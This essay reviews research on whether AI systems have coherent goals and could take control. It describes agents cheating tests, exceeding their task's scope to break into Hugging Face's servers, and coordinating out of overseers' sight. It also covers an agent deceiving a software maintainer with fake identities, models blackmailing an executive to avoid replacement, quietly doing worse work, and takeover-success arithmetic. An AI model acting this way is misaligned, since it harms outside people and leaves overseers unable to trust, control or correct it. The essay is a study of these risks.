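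Longer horizons are compatible with what Hägele and colleagues found, because an agent can fail much less often while a growing share of its remaining failures comes from variance. This happened with the two models whose error fell by 80%.

The time horizon is limited evidence of persistence. A model with a horizon of 12 hours still fails at half the tasks of that length. METR changed its method in March 2026, which reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. Success also takes skill, so a model could improve its horizon by solving problems more quickly without becoming more persistent. Because METR always supplies the aim, a long horizon is good evidence that a model can stay with a task it is given, but it isn't evidence about whether the model has a standing aim.

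### Consistent choices between outcomes

An agent could work steadily at one task all day and still have circular preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested directly for coherent preferences by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair several times and in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

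They then tried to explain each model's choices with a single set of utilities. In their statistical model, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84% of the time. When these predictions match choices that the researchers did not use to work out the utilities, the preferences are fairly coherent.

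The predictions became more accurate as models became more capable. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would make a quarter of triples circular. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their own highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

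Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed later, which resembles what Omohundro predicted for machines with a definite utility function. But they were also more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. The researchers add that these results don't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

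### More of a good thing

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) that this method makes models look more coherent than they are. Fitting utilities to a fixed list of choices is easy. A harder test is whether the same utilities explain choices about slightly different outcomes. Suppose a model prefers that a village get a clinic rather than a library, and also prefers an improved clinic to the original one. It should then choose the improved clinic over the library. If it chooses the library, its preferences are circular.

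They took 100 statements from the earlier study and wrote six variations on each, three less attractive than the original and three more attractive. They then had the model choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. For each of the 30 comparisons, a model passed only if, at all six steps from the least attractive version to the most, it chose the more attractive version at least as often as the one before.

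Models passed 59.5% of the time on average, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on, passed 80.1% of the time. But when models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. So they could usually tell which version was better, but often failed to apply that judgement when they compared each version with something else.

Size didn't explain the differences, but reasoning helped every version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

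| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict. A model would fail if it chose a statement in 10 of 20 runs and an improved version in only 9, even if its choices otherwise rose steadily. When Ajayi and colleagues fitted the closest steadily rising curve to each set of results, it matched them well, so most models had a preference in the right direction, with some dips. Models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where people also disagree, and best on protecting life and species. Unfortunately, the researchers left out the original study's statements about power-seeking and self-preservation, the preferences that matter most to the takeover argument. Those statements already came in graded versions.

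### Several rankings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether a model that contradicts itself has one ranking but makes errors in applying it. They asked seven open models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and they presented every pair in both orders and with four different wordings.

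Suppose a model has a consistent ranking and makes only random errors. If it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time, because A and C are further apart in its ranking. In nearly all the tests, the models broke this rule more often than chance could explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

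Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model behaves as if it had several rankings, each consistent, and used one of them for each answer. The company board with circular majority votes worked like this, since each director's own ranking was consistent. For the runaway car, the researchers estimated that DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B had only one. But on jokes, Gemma 4 had about three.

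A model with several rankings does not always have several sets of values. OLMo 3 7B also had the equivalent of nearly five rankings for the populations of American cities, which have only one correct order, so those rankings may just be different ways of guessing. The researchers say only that the choices look as though separate rankings produced them, and don't claim to have found such rankings inside the networks.

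These results need not contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues. The models were fairly small, with at most 35 billion weights, and Mazeika's group also found more cycles in smaller models. The tasks also compared things of the same kind, such as two jokes, whereas many of the 500 outcomes in Mazeika's study were very different. Humans, too, are most likely to contradict themselves when they value the options almost equally.

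If a model does switch between rankings, its average behaviour is a poor guide to any single run. A model that gives inconsistent answers over thousands of tests could still act on consistent values throughout a task, if it used the same ranking from start to finish. A developer who saw only the test answers might conclude that the model has no definite values.

A model can also contradict itself in the same way every time. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If a model estimates that the person would pay $500 for one flight and $400 for another, it should also estimate a difference of $100 when asked to compare the two directly. The direct comparisons persistently differed from the separate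 estimates, even when the researchers averaged over repeated runs. These were judgements about somebody else's preferences, so they don't show what the models themselves prefer.

### Do the preferences affect behaviour?

Even a perfectly consistent ranking might not affect what a model does outside a questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the forced choices and found coherent preferences. On average, a single ranking predicted 94.4% of new choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving the lives of people of a certain nationality. The model had ranked some of these outcomes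 high and others low.

A panel of other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome was attached to each. The panel preferred the work for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models being tested could do better work, though, since the panel preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the prompt stressed the importance of performing well.

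Harmful consequences did make a difference. When winning would fund a plainly harmful cause, the panel preferred the model's work to work with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. They chose causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose. This result is encouraging if developers have chosen the right things to oppose, but it also suggests that a model can act on a value by quietly doing worse work.

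For the takeover argument, a system's preferences matter only if they affect its actions. In the condition for seizing power, V is how much the system values its goal when it decides what to do, and a questionnaire can't measure this if the answers don't influence the decision. Zhou and Ackerman's result is a good reason not to infer V from a model's stated ranking. It is weaker evidence that V is small, because they tested whether models would write better for an outcome they preferred. A model might put no extra effort into an essay and still choose, between two actions, the one that leads to the outcome it ranks higher.

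## Unauthorised actions by current AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents under test broke into one company's servers and tried to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. Each agent had a task in plain words, but nobody had asked for either of these actions or programmed them in as goals. None of these cases was an attempt at takeover, but they show how far a learned system will go for an aim as small as passing a test. Questionnaires and essay contests cannot show what a model does when something blocks its task.

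### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into computer systems. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to obtain a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, no other method counts. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full ability.

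From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

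According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with fewer safeguards than customers get.

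Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so they did not need Hugging Face to get their flags. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have handed in the flags and received full marks. Instead they spent days trying to find out how the imagined check worked and how to fool it, hoping that private data at Hugging Face would contain clues.

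Wijk and colleagues used AI to sort through the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. Most of these agents had several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
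| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or records were the main reason for about 30. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think the scorer mattered more, because many agents were already confident that their task had no solution.

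The figures in the table are rough. The investigators had no time to check the sorting in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did the sorting, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

### They knew it was out of bounds

In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls incidents like this "genie behavior". The phrase recalls Yudkowsky's wish-granting device, which does exactly what its settings specify, regardless of what its user meant. If that comparison were right, the critics would have a point, because the danger would come from literal-mindedness.

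But a literal-minded agent would have kept to the weakness named in its instructions, which ruled out everything else. The agents broke the letter of their instructions as well as the spirit, and they usually knew it. Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of the agents' reasoning and found no case where an agent thought the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the scope of its task but carried on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents were much closer to the machine in the replies to Loosemore, which understands what its makers want but gives it too little weight.

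A few agents gave more weight to ethical concerns. One looked at what the others were doing, judged it malicious and refused to take part. Another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks", but kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents first. One objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the email was never sent. No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered doing so.

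OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward. In another task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website did not allow. The agent took control of the machine it was working on to change the time, and training rewarded that too. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on.

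The cooperation may have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes this also taught them to cooperate through improvised channels. Nobody specified either tendency. This is fairly good evidence for a modest version of Premise 3, although OpenAI inferred these causes afterwards and has not shown that removing these rewards would have prevented the attack.

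### Zeal, power or a bad test?

OpenAI says the agents acted this way to solve the evaluation. A Hugging Face employee who worked on Hugging Face's report came to a similar view. He said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious while it mapped out what it could do (Fortune, 2026). On this reading, the agents carried out the attack because they were overzealous in pursuing a narrow task.

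People sometimes offer this as an alternative to instrumental convergence, but the two are compatible, since the theory doesn't require agents to bear anyone ill will. The condition for seizing power in an earlier section also applies to smaller transgressions. An agent with an impossible task has no chance of success within its limits, so p₀ is 0, and breaking the rules is worthwhile by its own standards if

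q × p₁ > c / V

If the agent thinks a break-in has a 1% chance of letting it pass, it will go ahead unless it minds the break-in at least a hundredth as much as it values passing. Impossible tasks therefore lead models to break rules they would follow if they respected the rules slightly more or had slightly more hope of succeeding honestly.

The agents followed only part of the pattern Bostrom predicted. They collected credentials and computing resources they had no immediate use for, and some wrote that general capabilities would be useful to the whole group. But many were willing to end their own runs. To learn about the scorer, the group needed volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteer's own task. One agent, which had a very large budget left, hesitated but then decided that its chances were already poor: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."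 Gallow found no general bias towards survival even in a perfectly rational agent with random desires, and these agents did not seem to have much of one either.

Researchers could find out whether an agent seeks power only to complete its task, or more generally, by letting it pass its test and then leaving it running with the access it had gained. The task would explain its behaviour if it then stopped or gave up the access, but not if it kept collecting credentials. The incident doesn't settle the question, because the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for, and a large share of them stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

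OpenAI could test how much the badly designed evaluation was to blame by running the same models on tasks that are all solvable and telling them exactly how it scores the answers. In related experiments, it gave agents the software and instructions that its customers' agents get, and their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and has an interest in reporting that its products are safe, but a difference that large suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. It does not bring the rate to zero. If half of all runs had gone wrong before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 50 bad runs in every 10,000.

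The agents may also have been acting out a story. When they found the messages, one wrote "OH MY GOD!", and they later talked about "the collective" and asked volunteers whether they accepted "permadeath", a word from video games. A model trained on a lot of fiction about hackers and machine uprisings might take on such a role. To test this, researchers could keep the incentives the same and rewrite the messages on the board as dull maintenance notes. If far fewer agents joined in, the dramatic wording would have mattered. I don't expect role-play to explain everything, since the agents' detailed work on the scorer served their tasks and had little to do with a story.

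The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Answers to these two questions would help most. The Decoder reports that METR itself had put both on its list of what a full investigation should cover.

### A fake reviewer on GitHub

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two simulated computer networks that it uses to test hacking ability, using seven models in a total of 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests and actions. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs.

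Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in 1 of its 35 runs (3%). The remaining models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so they provide far fewer than 19 independent pieces of evidence.

That agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it and had a second account vouch for the code. It planned to wait a few minutes before posting from that account so the support would look independent. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

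The agent had chosen the wrong project. It seems to have mistakenly believed that the project was connected to its task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in a blog post about the incident. Willison (2026) finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had connected the agents to the internet and removed the filters.

The configuration explains how the agents could reach real people, but only partly why they tried to. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its scope to solve the challenge. This resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. But AISI says that in some runs the agent went out of bounds even though it had all the instructions it needed. To measure the effect of the mistake, AISI would need to compare how often the same model goes out of bounds with correct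 and incorrect prompts. With only ten bad runs, the comparison would be imprecise, so AISI would need to repeat the test many more times in a sealed environment.

AISI also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think models with alignment training needed to be told. It is unsure whether the agent understood that the people were real. An agent that believes everything on its screen is part of an exercise might treat a maintainer as fictional. A fair test would involve telling the agent plainly that the people are real and that contacting them is forbidden. If the deception continued, neither a misunderstanding nor a missing instruction could explain it.

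In one respect, these agents look less like power-seekers than OpenAI's did. None of them tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems, which could have stopped them. OpenAI's agents did attack the company's infrastructure, although the attempt it describes in most detail was meant to make the task easier.

### Blackmail in a made-up company

Incidents are hard to interpret because several things go wrong at once, but in a controlled experiment researchers can change one thing at a time. Aengus Lynch and colleagues did this in *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025. They gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was going to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair.

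Many of the models threatened to expose him. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The model had two possible motives: it faced replacement, and the company's plans conflicted with a goal in its instructions. When the researchers removed both, no model misbehaved, but either one alone was enough to produce harmful behaviour in some models. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced the harmful behaviour but did not eliminate it.

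So the models were responding to their situation, not just writing threatening emails out of habit. This looks more like instrumental convergence than anything in the 2026 incidents does, since a model that blackmails someone to avoid replacement is protecting itself. But the scenario was extremely contrived. It gave the model a secret, a deadline and a villain, and left it few other ways to respond. In a thriller, this setup would lead to blackmail, and a model trained to continue text may have been following that pattern.

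In the paper, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it stated that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. This counts against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious test. It doesn't rule out that the model was following a familiar plot, because it could do that without assessing whether the situation was a test. Researchers could test this by hiding the executive's affair among thousands of ordinary emails and giving the model a proper channel for objecting to its replacement. If the model still searched for something to use against the executive, the familiar plot would no longer be a good explanation.

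The models in this study are now old, and the researchers knew of no such behaviour in real use, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often today's agents would blackmail anyone. The AISI runs produced far fewer cases, but they are better evidence that a model will deceive real people without a script that encourages it.

### Some runs and not others

Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs. In one of the other nine, an agent worked on the same deception for more than a day and adapted it when people objected. If we count going out of bounds as the only kind of error, Mythos 5's error-incoherence would be 0.79. That score might suggest that its failures had no purpose, but it doesn't rule out sustained deception like this.

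A low rate is also less reassuring when one run can influence others. About 20% of the agents on the message board had taken part in the attack before one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, over 90% had. The agent that refused and the agent that found the way in were both unusual, but only the second agent's choice spread. In the AISI runs, too, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Multiplying the number of runs by the rate in isolated tests will underestimate the danger in such cases, because the runs are not independent.

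### Small aims with lasting effects

All the agents in the two incidents had local goals. They were trying to pass a test or help other agents pass theirs, and a pass mark would have been enough. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents often reasoned about how to fool the scorer and how to evade automated security checks at both companies, but only rarely about how to avoid being noticed by people. In the examples the investigators saw, the agents mostly worked around a security check because it blocked their next step. When Hugging Face cut off the agents still running on 13 July, some of them assumed the service was down and decided to wait. Neither report describes an agent whose goal was lasting control over anyone. OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents were doing, but it could still shut them down once it did, so any loss of control was temporary.

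But these aims outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the main message board was running short of budget when another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent sent its notes to the newcomer, which then directed hundreds of others. A series of short-lived agents kept the project going by writing things down, as a research institute does, whereas Soares and Yudkowsky expect long projects to require persistent agents.

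The access that agents gained could also outlast them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model in a separate test came across material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems.

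## Whether inconsistent systems could take control

OpenAI's agents kept an attack going for days, but only to cheat in a test, and people could still shut them down. Taking lasting control of humanity's future would require a much longer effort against far more resistance. Premise 5 of the takeover argument is that the systems that try to take control will be able to, but a system that keeps losing track of its aims seems unlikely to succeed.

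### The hot mess theory

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google, made the best-known case for this view in the essay containing his survey of intelligence and coherence. According to his "hot mess theory", more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He thinks the usual story about misaligned AI assumes that a superintelligent machine would also be "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent than any person or institution.

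He doubts this for several reasons. Pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, and he expects it to become harder to satisfy as a system grows more complex. When the language models of 2023 behaved unexpectedly, they were almost never pursuing a clear goal of their own. They did something ill-conceived that depended on the wording of the prompt or on chance. Training does not guarantee coherence either. In reinforcement learning, a model often learns from outdated records and from the estimates of a second network that is still changing, so the process usually has no single fixed objective.

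Sohl-Dickstein suggests that what an agent can achieve is roughly a product:

effective capability = total capability × fraction of it applied coherently

A brilliant engineer who spends nine-tenths of her effort undoing her own work achieves no more than a steady colleague with a tenth of her ability. If AI systems are like this engineer, their failures should look more like industrial accidents than the overthrow of governments. The failures should also be less surprising, because Sohl-Dickstein expects an incoherent system to show its faults at every stage of development, whereas a supercoherent one might cooperate until its goal conflicted with ours.

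Sohl-Dickstein recognises that the formula allows a worse outcome. If total capability rises tenfold while the coherent fraction falls from a half to a fifth, effective capability still quadruples. Very intelligent systems might also make themselves more coherent, as Omohundro predicted. Sohl-Dickstein proposes watching for intelligence and coherence starting to rise together, and treating that as a warning.

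The later measurements by Hägele and colleagues don't tell us what the coherent fraction is, because error-incoherence describes only a model's mistakes.

### A plan with twenty steps

Small lapses add up over a long plan. Imagine that a takeover requires twenty steps, such as getting money, renting computers that the developer doesn't know about and moving a copy of the system onto them. At each step the system has a 90% chance of staying on course. Otherwise it forgets what it was doing or starts on something else. If a single lapse ends the plan, the system completes it with probability

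0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

If a system has a 0.1 probability of lapsing at each step of a 20-step plan but recovers from half of its lapses, it gets through each step with probability 0.95 and completes the plan with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

| Lapses the system recovers from | Chance of passing each step | Chance of completing 20 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
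| Half | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 82% | 37% |

These figures are illustrative, and they leave out anyone who tries to stop the system. But the same arithmetic applies to ordinary work. Such lapses would also ruin a twenty-step plan to move a bank's records to new computers, and developers want to sell AI that can do that kind of work. They will try to make lapses rarer and recovery more common, so the protection that lapses provide against takeover will weaken as AI becomes more useful. It may weaken more slowly than ordinary work improves, because a bank's staff will tell a system when it has strayed from the plan, whereas a system working in secret has to catch its own lapses.

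An inconsistent system could get some help from copies of itself. Suppose three copies vote before each step, each has a 90% chance of being on course, and their lapses are independent. The majority is then on course with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972, which raises the chance of completing twenty steps from 12% to about 57%. Voting beforehand also avoids the problem that actions can't be averaged after they are taken.

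However, copies of one model have the same weights, so they may lapse in the same places, and voting can't correct a lapse that every copy makes. The copies also have to share an aim. If one copy acquired a harmful aim from an odd prompt, two copies that never saw the prompt might treat its plan as a lapse and vote it down.

Sohl-Dickstein suggests that human organisations may correct for their members' inconsistency. He wonders whether a company's internal rules let it direct many people towards a more coherent goal than any of them could pursue alone. He also suggests that AI developers might do better to build frameworks in which many models work together. If he is right, a group of inconsistent models could also be better at a takeover than a single model.

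### One run in a hundred

A company that uses an AI system at scale runs it many times, so even a rare tendency will probably show itself. If each of 500 independent runs has a 1% chance of including an attempt to seize control, the chance of at least one attempt is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

Most attempts by an inconsistent system would fail. If each attempt has the 12% chance of success calculated above, a single run has a 0.12% chance of leading to a takeover, and the chance of at least one takeover in 500 runs is about 45%.

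This assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. If people noticed every failure and withdrew the system after the first one, the chance of a takeover could never exceed 12%, however many runs there were, because only the first attempt would count. If they noticed half of the failures, the chance that a success came before a noticed failure would be at most

0.12 / (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.5) ≈ 0.21

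Inconsistency protects people mainly by producing failures they can learn from, and only if people act on those failures. This supports Sohl-Dickstein's point that incoherent systems are less likely to surprise us. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* questions whether faults will always be obvious, and adds that a clever, coherent system could pretend to be less coherent than it is. People may also misread a failure they notice. If a system makes many strange mistakes, an engineer who finds that it has copied some passwords may assume this is another one.

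The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which we can't infer from an average rate of 1%. Each run might have its own 1% chance of going wrong because of randomness in how the model chooses its words. Or there might be a 1% chance that this version of the model has a flaw that affects every run. In either case, the average number of bad runs is five. But in the second case, there is a 99% chance that no run goes wrong and a 1% chance that all 500 copies go wrong together, which would be much harder to contain.

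Real systems fall between these extremes. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved when a prompt mentioned fishing, so 500 runs on tax returns might produce no incidents while runs at a fishing-tackle shop produced dozens. Runs are close to independent when their tasks vary, the copies can't communicate, and no shared event, such as a software update, affects them all. OpenAI's agents were no longer independent once they found a message board.

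One bad run is enough for an inconsistent system to take control only if its effects outlast it and people cannot undo them. A stolen password isn't enough if its owner can change it. A copy of the model on a hidden computer might be, but it would be as inconsistent as the original. If the original had only a 1% chance of trying to escape, the copy might well go back to answering questions as usual. To be a lasting threat, it would need something to keep it pursuing the same aim, such as written instructions from the run that released it.

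### Humans and gorillas

Humans dominate the planet despite being inconsistent, as many people have pointed out in reply to Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. A commenter on *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* observes that humans control the fate of gorillas and trees, even though trees do not sabotage themselves. One reader of Sohl-Dickstein's essay thinks his argument requires the premise that a more powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent. That premise is clearly false, but the reading is unfair, because Sohl-Dickstein allows that greater ability can make up for lost coherence.

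The comparison does show that a species can dominate others without anything like a single utility function, and without anyone intending it. People endangered gorillas without setting out to, by clearing forests for farms and mines and hunting for meat, mostly with little thought for the gorillas. Lauro Langosco, who led the CoinRun study, suggests asking how much influence a system has on its environment instead of whether it is coherent or a mess.

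The comparison fails in other respects. Gorillas did not build or train the first humans, examine their brain activity or choose which ones to copy, whereas developers can do all of this to AI systems, at least to some extent. Humans also spread over many thousands of years, and no other species organised against them.

Humans are also quite consistent about some things. Most people want food, safety and a good life for their children throughout their lives, even if they break every diet they start. Sohl-Dickstein's raters judged living creatures to be far more coherent than AI models of similar intelligence. He suggests that evolution may explain this, since it keeps extra intelligence only if animals use it to survive and reproduce. AI models have not gone through the same process. But the commenter who mentioned gorillas argues that because AI develops so differently from animals, a trend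 among animals gives little reason to expect incoherent AI. Although the human case is good evidence that dominance doesn't require perfect coherence, it is therefore poor evidence about how coherent AI will be.

*Notes* also describes a hypothetical in which the US Congress, one of the least coherent organisations in the survey, has the power to achieve almost anything it wants. Congress would presumably still take useful intermediate steps, such as keeping that power. This supports Premise 4 but doesn't help much with Premise 5, because the example assumes Congress already has the power. The hot mess theory casts doubt on whether an equally disorganised AI could win power from the people who have it now, though it wouldn't need to if people handed it over.

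### Getting what we measure

Sohl-Dickstein takes this possibility seriously. In a footnote, he lists several disasters he considers at least as plausible as a misaligned superintelligence. In one, AI outcompetes people at every kind of paid work, and they live on their savings until they can no longer afford food. *Notes* reports that he later said it was worryingly plausible that people could lose control of a collection of hot messes.

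The philosopher Adam Bales, as summarised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), distinguishes several ways AI systems might take control. They might dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate people by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise people by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. A paperclip maximiser would dominate people, but AI systems can incapacitate or disenfranchise them without aiming to.

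Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, told an influential story of this kind in 2019 in *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test a hundred messages and keep the one that persuades the most voters to support Alice. It can't use the same method to help a voter work out whether Alice would make society better, because it can't quickly measure whether it has succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so it improves our ability to get what we can measure more than our ability to get what we care about.

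Police forces, for example, want to prevent crime but measure reported crime. An AI system that tries enough strategies will find that discouraging complaints lowers the figure more easily than catching burglars does. At first, people notice and choose a better measure. As society grows more complicated, they need AI to help choose the measures too, and they have to judge that AI by something measurable. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple targets work against any large attempt to fix the problem.

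Christiano does not expect a clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In his scenario, people really do get richer for a while. Some countries may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily.

This route requires systems that are good at narrow tasks, but they don't need a lasting goal. The police system only has to reduce this month's figures, and the system that replaces it next year can start afresh. Inconsistent preferences would hardly matter. A police system that preferred one slogan on Mondays and another on Tuesdays could still learn which slogans kept complaints down.

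A system that kept losing track of its task would be less dangerous, but mainly because people would stop using it. Once people depended on systems that worked, they might be unable to change course. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compares such systems to 100 billion employees who do nearly all the work. People would then have no other way to get things done, and the employees could stop them from going back.

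### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano's systems each pursue a target. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a decline in human influence that could happen even if many of the systems had no goals. People influence governments and companies directly by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have indirect influence because institutions have so far needed them to function. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI weakens both kinds of influence as it replaces human work and thought.

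Indirect influence is easy to overlook. A government that neglects its schools will have fewer skilled workers to tax, and one that mistreats its soldiers may be disobeyed. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and machines guard the borders, neither threat matters much, even though everyone still has a vote. These effects can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend more on shaping what people read and watch, which affects elections, and the winners may then protect those companies.

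Much of this could happen with software that answers questions and pursues no goals, because competition between companies would drive the change. An insurance company that replaces its clerks with a program no longer has a reason to consider what clerks want, whether or not the program has goals. The change might begin before AI systems work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will first have to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are cheaper and faster but their work reflects human values less well, more of the important work in the economy will move away from those values.

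It is a loss of control without an attempted takeover, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people could be numerous and prosperous and still count as permanently disempowered if they had lost meaningful influence and had no realistic way of regaining it.

### Would everyone lose control?

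*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* objects that people who no longer earn wages can still own companies, land and computers, and that superhuman AI could invest the income for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. For example, if AI earned 60 of every 100 units of income and the state took half of that for its citizens, people would still receive 70. As long as people had most of the money, they could also influence culture through what they bought.

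This future might be extremely unequal, because only some people own much capital. But if a few owners and officials end up with all the power, AI has not taken over, because people still control the future. *Thoughts* argues that it is hard to see how the most powerful people would also lose power. The leaders of the main AI companies and of countries such as the United States and China are few enough to bargain with one another. If their AI systems are truthful, they will warn these leaders that they are about to lose everything. The essay's guess is that a future in which developers solve alignment and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

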